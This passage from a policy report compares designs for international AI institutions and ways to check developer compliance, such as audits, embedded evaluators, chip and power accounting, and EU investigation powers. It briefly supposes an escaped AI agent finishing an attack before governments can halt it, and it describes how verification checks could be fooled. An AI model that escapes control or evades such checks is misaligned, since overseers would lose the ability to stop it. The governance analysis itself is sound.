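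Disclosing who took part in drafting would also help. NIST's AI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement, has grown to about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency has not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST plans to admit new members with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis, which favours organisations with staff ready to apply. If a drafting group published its members' employers, the comments it received and its reasons for rejecting any, outsiders could at least check whether it weakened a limit after a developer objected.

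## Which institutions might administer the standards

Once a committee has drafted a standard, somebody has to keep it up to date, help governments apply it and check that they do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies could perform. Four involve rules: setting standards, helping countries put them into practice, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The other four involve the technology: researching safety, building agreement on risks and benefits, developing frontier AI, and giving more people access to it.

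The five main designs for an institution cover different parts of this list. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a new body would raise money much as similar organisations do now.

| Design | Members | What the body decides | What it may inspect | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries, as in civil aviation | Governments that want their regulation certified | Minimum standards, and which countries meet them | National laws and regulators, and companies if their government asks | Member governments |
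| Inspecting agency, as in nuclear energy | Governments that accept inspection | Whether countries have kept their commitments | Data centres, chips, records and perhaps models | Member governments, with richer ones paying more |
| Club of regulators, as in finance | Regulators from a limited group of countries | Shared standards, by consensus | Members' rules, through reviews by other members | The members or a host institution |
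| UN institution | All UN member states | Whatever the states authorise it to decide | Nothing at present | UN member states and donors |
| Joint laboratory, as in particle physics | Governments that sign the founding agreement | Which advanced systems to build, and when everyone else must stop | Outside projects large enough to need its permission | The signatory governments |

### Certifying countries

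In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or AI models, an approach they call jurisdictional certification. They base the proposal partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries. ICAO sets minimum safety standards, audits how well governments oversee aviation, and publishes the results.

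ICAO leaves enforcement to its members. If a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, the US aviation regulator can bar that country's airlines, and China and the EU have related policies. An airline that wants to fly to the largest markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home.

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train the model from the earlier example, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the IAIO, the process might go like this:

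1. The IAIO agrees a standard with national regulators, after consulting companies and outside experts. Among other things, it requires countries to license frontier models and make developers test them for cyberattack ability.
2. Canada turns the standard into law. Trager and colleagues sketch separate licences for AI companies, large data centres and individual models.
3. The company gets its own licence by showing that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past. It rents computing power from a licensed data centre. The sketch suggests licensing any centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
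4. The company applies for a licence for the model, which it needs because the run is twelve times the suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP. It describes its training methods, data and hardware to the Canadian regulator, and either the company or a third party assesses the risks.
5. The regulator checks that the run takes place on the hardware the company declared. After the tests, it sets conditions for release, such as who may fine-tune the model and how the company must protect the weights.
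6. The IAIO audits Canada. It checks whether the law matches the standard and whether the regulator can enforce it.
7. If Canada passes, other certified countries admit its AI products. If it fails, they can refuse them, including products from Canadian companies that did nothing wrong.

The company deals only with Canadian officials, and the IAIO doesn't need a copy of the model. Canada has some freedom in how it writes its law, as long as the law meets the minimum. A group of like-minded governments could pay to set up the IAIO, and member contributions could cover its running costs, as they mostly do at ICAO.

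The audit is the part most likely to go wrong. A government could pass a good law, hire capable staff and still let a favoured company skip a test, and auditors who saw only the regulator's files might miss it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, tries to deal with a similar problem by assessing results as well as laws, rating each country on 11 outcomes. The IAIO could do the same, but it would have to decide what counts as a good result when the aim is to prevent rare disasters.

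Large countries would be difficult to penalise. Other countries could manage without Canadian models if Canada lost its certificate, but if the US lost its certificate, they would have to give up products from most of the leading developers. They would therefore have a strong reason to let the US keep it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in the stricter version of their scheme, in which a country has to restrict trade with uncertified countries to keep its own certificate. That version could unravel if a few key markets left.

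The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in civilian AI and think military agreements will take longer. Starting with civilian AI is reasonable, but a government could avoid the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

The proposal was for countries to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Three years after the Bletchley summit, nobody has set up the organisation.

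### Sending in international inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has its own inspectors. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a similar body for the most advanced AI. An outside inspector can be more convincing than a national one. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to a lift company's. People would have less faith in a lift if its only inspection notice came from the building's owner.

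Much of a nuclear inspector's work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109.8 kg, the missing 0.2 kg may be measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors have to be able to detect a gap of that size.

AI has some things that inspectors could count, but the comparison soon breaks down.

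| What nuclear inspectors can do | Closest equivalent in AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh uranium and plutonium | Count specialised chips | The same chips can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations |
| Seal a container and later check the seal | Secure the machines that hold the weights | A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place |
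| Compare a missing amount with the amount needed for a bomb | Compare a training run with a compute threshold | Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation |
| Look for physical traces of secret nuclear work | Look for large data centres | A developer can run a stolen or distilled model on far less equipment than it took to train the original |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so there is no missing amount to detect. Falling costs would also mean that many more organisations need inspecting. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million four years later.

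An AI agency would also face different politics from the IAEA. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors verify the declarations of countries that don't have nuclear weapons. An AI agency would need to inspect the leading countries most closely, because they have the frontier developers. The nuclear powers accepted the IAEA partly because they all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues see less common ground on AI, though they note that the major powers share an interest in preventing catastrophes and keeping dangerous models away from small groups.

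The IAEA also can't itself punish a country. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the US and China each have a veto. If an AI inspectorate had the same arrangement, either country could block penalties for its own violations. The inspectorate would work better for a narrow task, such as checking the number of chips in declared data centres, than as the main judge of whether frontier models are safe.

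### A club of regulators

The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, along with institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. The FSB has no treaty and no inspectors. Its members agree on policies by consensus, put them into effect at home, and then review one another's progress. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, hosts and funds the FSB's staff.

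An AI club could work in much the same way. Its members might agree that developers must test frontier models for cyberattack ability before release and report the test harness and number of runs in the same format. The EU could write this into its Code of Practice, while Britain or Japan could pass a new law. A year later, officials from two other members could visit each regulator to see what it had done.

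A club of like-minded countries is probably the quickest design to set up. Trager and colleagues point out that such countries are more willing to share information and to trust one another's judgement when they can't share it. As with standards written by the Seoul signatories alone, the club's standards would have less legitimacy in other countries. Ho and colleagues add that starting with a club may make it harder to enlist those countries later, but they also note that many countries outside FATF adopt its standards because they think doing so is in their own interest.

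Members may also fail to do what they agreed to do. The Basel Committee, which writes banking standards and belongs to the FSB, wanted countries to apply the last part of its Basel III rules from January 2023. The US and the EU missed that date. Banks could tolerate the delay, but developers might release several generations of frontier AI models during a two-year gap in rules.

A more basic problem is that few governments have a suitable regulator to send. The FSB's members can already tell banks what to do. Most AI institutes have no such power over developers, so if the ten members of the Network formed the club, many would have to ask their legislatures for it. The EU's AI Office is an exception. California and New York also have binding laws, but American states don't normally get a seat in an international body of this kind.

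A club that grew out of the Network would start without China. If the G20 created the club instead, as it did the FSB, it would probably include China, but members would take longer to agree.

### A UN institution

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI considered an international AI agency in its final report in September 2024 but did not recommend one. It said governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime, it recommended lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The General Assembly created both in August 2025.

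The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and publish a yearly summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss rules and share experience. The General Assembly planned the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Tanner and colleagues concluded after the summer's summits that the UN forum was advancing.

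Neither body covers military AI, and neither can set a binding standard, inspect a developer or stop a release. The panel could still help an organisation that had those powers. For example, if its members found that models trained with 10^24 FLOP could now do what once took 10^25, a standards body would have good reason to lower its compute threshold.

The panel resembles what Ho and colleagues call a Commission on Frontier AI. They compare it with the UN's climate panel, for which 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers in one assessment. There is much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and it goes out of date faster. Ho and colleagues therefore doubt whether a commission with broad political representation could reach scientific agreement effectively. They think smaller, less formal advisory groups may be able to respond faster.

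A full UN agency would go further than the panel and the Dialogue. It would give every country a voice, including the many with no frontier developer. But member states would have to agree on its powers, and those with the most to lose from inspection would have the most reason to weaken them. A UN agency can work reasonably well, as ICAO does, but the major powers agree on the purpose of aviation safety and may not agree on the purpose of an AI agency.

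For that reason, Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN. It could instead be an independent non-profit organisation, or a partnership between governments and private groups. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which helps run the internet's address system, is a non-profit created without a treaty. It has been effective, although some governments complain that they have too little control over it.

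### A joint laboratory

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes giving the work of building frontier models to a single laboratory that governments run together, while the other four designs leave it to companies. Miotti and Wasil call the laboratory the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, and credit the idea to an earlier paper by Hausenloy and colleagues. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

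MAGIC would be the world's only AGI project. Scientists from all the signatory countries would work there in a secure facility with an isolated network. Miotti and Wasil describe it as a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory, which member governments fund according to their national income.

The rules for all other developers would depend on two compute thresholds. Developers could carry on as before with models below the lower threshold. For models between the two, they would need to show that a system was safe before building it, and MAGIC or a regulator it had certified would oversee them. Only MAGIC could train models above the higher threshold, which Miotti and Wasil suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP.

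MAGIC would also maintain a system for emergencies. Officials would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm if the risk passed an agreed level, and order developers to stop training or withdraw a model. Miotti and Wasil want regular drills to measure how long this takes.

MAGIC's main attraction is that it would have no competitors. Its researchers could spend a year studying a model's behaviour before training a larger one, without worrying that a rival would overtake them. A company can't easily do that, even if its staff would like to.

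But the proposed cap would now be drastic, at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. It would prohibit companies from training any new model large enough to count as "frontier" in California. Governments could choose a higher cap, but that would allow some of the private competition that MAGIC is supposed to end.

A single large country could also undermine the scheme by staying out. Its companies would keep training larger models while everyone else's stopped, and MAGIC would again be racing against them. So the laboratory depends on nearly universal agreement to the cap and some way of detecting violations, which is more than any of the other designs requires at the start.

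Ho and colleagues discuss a more modest joint laboratory, an AI Safety Project, that would research safety and leave companies free to build frontier models. A few governments could start it, but it would need access to the companies' models. Companies might refuse because researchers could copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the models. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can study new systems as colleagues build them. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both. Some of the work could also use older models, which companies would have less reason to guard.

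### Which functions belong together

Governments could combine several of these designs. Ho and colleagues think a scientific commission would work well alongside a joint safety project, because the project could fill gaps in the research that the commission reviews. They also suggest offering countries access to advanced AI as a reward for accepting the rules. A separate partnership, modelled on the vaccine alliance Gavi, could buy or develop the technology and distribute it to members.

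Ho and colleagues want to separate the scientists who assess the risks from the officials who act on their findings. Otherwise, a government that expected a report to justify new restrictions could pressure the scientists writing it.

MAGIC's researchers would help world leaders decide when the evidence was good enough to build a more powerful system. Like OpenAI's internal safety group, they would be judging their own organisation's project, so a separate organisation should make that decision.

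A plausible sequence would start with a club of regulators, which could use the UN panel's assessments as evidence, and add certification as more countries set up their own regulators. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group could start while wider talks continue, and that the prospect of a smaller agreement going ahead could help those talks succeed.

### What the companies have proposed

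OpenAI has proposed an international body several times in 2026. On 13 May, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the US could lead a worldwide organisation with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared it to the IAEA and suggested creating it by linking the American AI institute with those of other countries. Those institutes have none of the IAEA's inspection rights, so linking them would create a body much closer to a club like the FSB.

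In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set a more ambitious aim in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They want an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work or society needs time to catch up. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), from the same month, would make the US institute the main federal body for frontier safety. A stronger national institute would also be a more useful member of an international group.

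In the Financial Times, Altman described a US-led forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for the forum to set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Ho and colleagues divide those functions among three institutions. Altman named aviation, finance and the IAEA as models. The central bodies in these models have very different powers, and choosing between the models matters more than comparing the forum with any one of them.

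By September, OpenAI was asking for shared rules on when to slow or stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for "compatible international approaches" to making that decision and to measuring capabilities. Compatible approaches could leave each country with its own rules, which would be easier to negotiate but would leave more room for weak ones.

Anthropic has put more emphasis on slowing down, saying in June that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours rules closer to those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA is a national regulator, so his preference would fit the Canadian regulator's role in the certification example, with an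 international body auditing the regulator's work.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in interviews in 2025 that the world might need a joint research laboratory like CERN, an inspecting agency like the IAEA, and a wider body in which many countries decide how to use the technology. This would combine three of the designs and keep research separate from inspection. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that he and Amodei both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer, but that they couldn't slow down alone. If they mean it, an international body would give them some assurance that their competitors will slow down too.

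### Concentrated power

An organisation that could halt frontier development everywhere might misuse that power, and so might a government that gained control of the organisation. Altman and Pachocki call for an international body, and in the same text they warn against concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals.

Lehane answers that frontier companies already write most of their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would spread power more widely. This argument is fairly convincing for certification or a club, because national governments would keep the power to punish companies. It is much less convincing for MAGIC, which would have the world's most capable AI as well as authority over everyone else's.

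Deciding who controls the emergency switch would be particularly hard. If thirty governments all had to agree to use it, an escaped AI agent could finish its attack before they did, but a director who could use it alone would have the power to stop any large AI project in the world. One compromise would let the director order a 72-hour halt, which would lapse unless a majority of governments voted to extend it.

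### Capture by the largest companies

The companies that an international body would oversee are also helping to design it. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that AI executives discussed a standards forum with heads of state at the G7 summit in June. A forum could turn the largest companies' existing practices into requirements, which would cost them little and make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Altman's plan to distribute AI through the forum could also bring new customers to the companies supplying the AI.

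*International Institutions for Advanced AI* had several contributors who worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the certification proposal had two who worked at Microsoft. This is a reason to look for proposals from people with no such ties, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' help only if governments and civil society take part in writing the standards and the standards are enforceable. Voting rules can help meet the first condition. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic groups, so businesses can't outvote the other two. Trager and colleagues also favour a permanent staff independent of the members. Companies could still influence a national regulator privately, and the international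 audit would have to look for that.

### Exclusion of poorer countries

A country with no frontier developer can still be harmed by a cyberattack that uses a model built elsewhere. Yet it might have no seat in a club, and under certification it could lose access to advanced chips and models because it can't afford a regulator. The countries that created the problem would then have written the rules and left other countries with some of the burden.

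Trager and colleagues would reserve places on the IAIO's board for countries without frontier developers. They would also let a government ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, so the government wouldn't have to pay for its own technical agency. An example from aviation suggests such help can work. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the US trained staff there, and the country resolved a significant safety problem.

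However, board seats need to come with real influence. The leading AI countries may refuse to join unless they get extra votes or permanent seats like those the most advanced nuclear countries hold at the IAEA. Requiring separate majorities among countries with frontier developers and countries without them could balance the two groups' influence. Either group could then block a standard, so this rule would suit major decisions better than routine updates.

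Access to AI models only partly addresses the wider inequality. Ho and colleagues warn that many countries also lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses to benefit from the models, and that a programme to supply these would be expensive and might do less good than spending the same money on existing development work.

### Leakage of secrets

Inspectors who learn how a company trains its models could pass the details to a rival or a foreign government, and hackers could steal whatever the international body stores. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. A leak could also help more people build dangerous models.

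Certification reduces this risk because national regulators deal with the companies and pass on only what the audit requires. But the people who set the standards may still need secret information. If a company finds a way to train its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model with a tenth of the computation, the new run takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^25. The international body should then lower the threshold, but the company won't want to explain why, and its rivals would learn from the size of the change alone that such a method exists.

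The body could avoid learning the method. Regulators can estimate how efficient training has become by comparing the computation used to train models with the models' test scores. A government could also recommend a lower threshold without giving its reasons, though other members would be less likely to agree.

The IAEA faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it began to use intelligence from national governments after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. It let only a few staff see the intelligence, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches. Governments could also brief the director general privately. Trager and colleagues think such measures would help an AI body, but expect leading countries to withhold some information anyway. The body would therefore need standards it can apply without knowing how a model works, such as a test of whether the model can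 break into a network.

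## How compliance would be checked and breaches penalised

Suppose a law requires developers to switch off each frontier model's safeguards and test its cyberattack ability before release. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion runs the test in March on an early version, which fails to complete an intrusion. The developer trains the model for two more months, skips the repeat test to save time, and releases the model in June. In its public report, it gives the March result and says it tested the model before release. It did test the March version, but the released version may be much better at hacking.

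Someone first has to notice. The methods differ in what they could reveal about the skipped test, and only some of them are ready.

| Method | What it could establish | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own reports | What the developer claims, in a form that others can later disprove | None | In use |
| Whistleblowers | That staff skipped the test, and perhaps why | What the employee already sees at work | In use, with legal protection in some places |
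| Third-party audits | Whether the developer tested the version it released | Test logs, version records, staff interviews | Basic audits are possible now, but auditors can't yet rule out deception |
| Embedded evaluators | That a test is missing, before the release | Accounts and meetings like those of employees | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised it |
| Chip counts, gate checks and cameras | How much computing a data centre could have done | Entry to declared data centres | Gate checks within about two years |
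| Power sensors, network taps and chip security features | Which model the developer trained, so that inspectors can test it | Devices at the data centre, or trusted chips | Needs more research |

### The developer's own reports

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the risk summaries that large developers publish must give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a similar duty and requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that others can check the claims more easily. But neither law asks for the date of a test or the exact model version tested, so a developer could leave out both.

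Publishing the claim is still risky for the developer, because California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, but an email sent in May in which a manager tells staff not to repeat the test would make that exemption much harder to use.

Incident reports probably wouldn't expose the breach. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. Illinois gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened. Both definitions mostly require actual harm, and even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A skipped test isn't an incident under either law, so the state might receive no report until the model had contributed to a disaster.

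### Whistleblowers

Some employees know that nobody repeated the test. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and these should include the engineers who ran the test in March. They can go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

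Under SB 53, an employee who sues over being punished for speaking up only has to show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections while amending it. If the developer had hired an outside firm for the March test, the people who knew most about it might have no protection.

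*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness as less certain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 20 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). With three people, it is 14%. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another, but they suggest that whistleblowing is better at exposing a large secret project than a single skipped test.

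Investigators would still need the records to confirm a tip, because the engineer may have seen only part of the testing or may have a grievance against a manager.

### Third-party audits

With those records, an auditor could easily find the breach. The auditor could ask for a digital fingerprint of the released model, a short code calculated from its weights, and compare it with the one in the test log. If the codes differ, the developer tested a different version from the one it released.

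In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, based on secure access to non-public information. Depending on the audit, this could include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if it is never released to the public.

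Most outside assessments fall well short of this. According to Brundage and colleagues, they rely on public information and products, and when developers allow more access, they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. The developer in the example could invite outside testers in March and not invite them back in May.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, so they might accept its word that the March log belongs to the June model. At level 2, a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on company statements. They would have a good chance of finding the mismatch,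 unless someone had forged the log. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could benefit from more demand for audits. The recommendation to expand auditing quickly therefore calls for some caution. This conflict of interest also makes the admission that the two highest levels aren't feasible more credible.

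Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

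An Illinois auditor would assess the developer's internal controls and check whether it had substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, but wouldn't decide whether that framework was strict enough. If the developer skipped the test before a release in June 2028, an auditor who arrived in January 2029 would find the problem seven months late. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. Under that rule, two more months of training would have cancelled any assurance based on the March version.

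Payment is a further problem, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and doesn't let the fee depend on the result, but an auditor who writes a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, as well as waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

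### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for long periods and could notice the gap in the test schedule in May, while there was still time to run the test. Biometric Update reports that Dario Amodei has proposed giving evaluators similar access to employees. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

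To catch a skipped test, evaluators would need to see the test schedule, logs and version history, and attend the meeting that approves the release. This requires no new technology. The difficult questions are who appoints the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whom they may tell about what they find. If a confidentiality agreement prevents them from telling a regulator, they can only urge managers to run the test, and those managers may be the people who decided to skip it.

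The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, but they work for the regulator, which makes them much more independent than an evaluator under contract to an AI company would be. Even a government inspector can become too close to the staff after a few years in the same office, so a standard should require evaluators to rotate. It should also protect their right to report a missing test without the company's permission. With those two rules, embedding looks like the best way to catch this kind of breach, because it is the only method in the table likely to reveal it before release.

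### Checking computing use between states

Auditors and evaluators need a government that allows them to work. If the developer's home government would prefer not to know about the skipped test, other governments need their own evidence. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts, say inspectors have to confirm both that a developer used its declared computing power as it claims and that it isn't secretly using more.

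Each country would first declare its large data centres and the chips inside them. Inspectors would count the chips and then monitor the gates, so that nobody could move chips in or out unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates gate and perimeter monitoring as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Cameras inside data centres are already standard, but international inspectors would need access to them or have to install their own.

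A chip count allows inspectors to estimate how much computing a site could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at half that speed for 90 days. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer declares 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run and another 2.2 × 10^25 for serving customers. That leaves 5 × 10^24 of the inspectors' estimated 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, which is half the EU's compute threshold. If the estimate is accurate to within 10%, the gap is larger than the possible error of 3.9 × 10^24. At 15%, the possible error is 5.8 × 10^24, so measurement error alone could explain the gap.

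Power meters can narrow the estimate, because chips use more electricity when they do more computation. This is harder in a building with several generations of chips, since older ones use more power for the same computation. Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work on chips that both sides trust and compare the results. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code or data to fool such a check, and they list this as an unsolved research problem.

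Two other approaches would give inspectors more detail. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Some taps could work with existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. Security features built into the chips could record what each chip did. Baker and colleagues think these features might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and countries might have to replace insecure chips.

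However, none of this accounting would show that a test was missing. A cyberattack test of 300 attempts, at 5 million tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is one forty-thousandth of the training run, far too little for a power meter to register reliably. Computing checks would help indirectly, by establishing which model the developer had trained and released, so that inspectors could run the missing test on it themselves. For most rules, Baker and colleagues treat the core of the problem as identifying the models, data and code, then running whatever tests the rules require.

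Staff can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues list six "layers" of verification, which are whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence, the two kinds of external device (taps and sensors) and the chip features. The staff-based methods are available sooner, but they can fail if people lie successfully. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually become confident that others were complying by using several methods that back one another up, but governments still have to build or test many of the technologies. The analysis covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it doesn't cover small models made by distillation.

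*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which inspectors would continuously check all chip use at declared sites. If the treaty's technical body decided that the available methods couldn't provide enough assurance, the site would have to switch off its AI chips, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

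That makes some sense for a treaty meant to prevent large-scale training, because one missed project could defeat its purpose, but it would be excessive for a testing standard. A data centre might serve millions of customers, and an imprecise power meter would not justify cutting them off. Governments could begin with chip counts, gate checks and interviews, and use the missing-test example to see whether they could reliably identify a model. They would also need to prevent abuse, since a device that enforces the rules by shutting down chips could also be used to attack a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

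### The power to demand evidence

Suppose an engineer reports the skipped test in July. What happens next depends heavily on which authority receives the report.

In Britain, AISI could ask the developer for its logs and for access to the June model, but it has no legal power to require either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that giving it that power would take legislation. They also credit AISI's voluntary testing before release with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But a developer that has skipped a test has a strong reason to stop cooperating.

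Even a developer willing to give AISI access to its models can't guarantee it. In September 2026, the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. A British law would strengthen AISI's position but wouldn't settle such disputes, because an American company could then face a legal demand from the British government and a conflicting request from its own.

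The European Commission has been able to use much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Its investigation could go like this:

1. The Commission requests the test logs and version records. It can fine the developer for withholding them or for supplying misleading information.
2. If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission demands access to the model so that it can run an evaluation. *Article 92*, on the European Commission's site, requires the demand to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the possible fine for refusing.
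3. Commission staff or independent experts examine the June model. They can run the test that the developer skipped.
4. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer can read the file and reply in writing.
5. The Commission decides whether to impose a fine. It can also require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

The detailed rules for these evaluations and proceedings took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover the technical means of access, the choice of experts, the protection of confidential information and time limits for bringing a case. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules would have let the Commission ask for source code, weights and access to the machines that host a model. Such access would let an evaluator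 examine more than the public version.

Running the missing test could change how serious the case is. If the June model still failed to complete an intrusion, the developer would have broken a rule but probably caused little danger. If it succeeded, the developer would have released a model with a serious ability that nobody had checked for, and the Commission would have grounds to act quickly.

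American states have less direct powers. SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue but doesn't give officials a right to test the model, so a case would rest mainly on documents and witnesses. Illinois relies on a private auditor for much of the investigation. Its attorney general can request the audit report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. Illinois also charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law.

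### What the breach would cost

National law, or EU law in Europe, would impose almost any penalty on the company itself. *Article 101*, on the European Commission's site, caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a turnover of T, the maximum is

max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the cap is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. For the developer in the example, with a turnover of €50 billion, the cap is €1.5 billion. The 3% figure sets the cap only when turnover is above €500 million.

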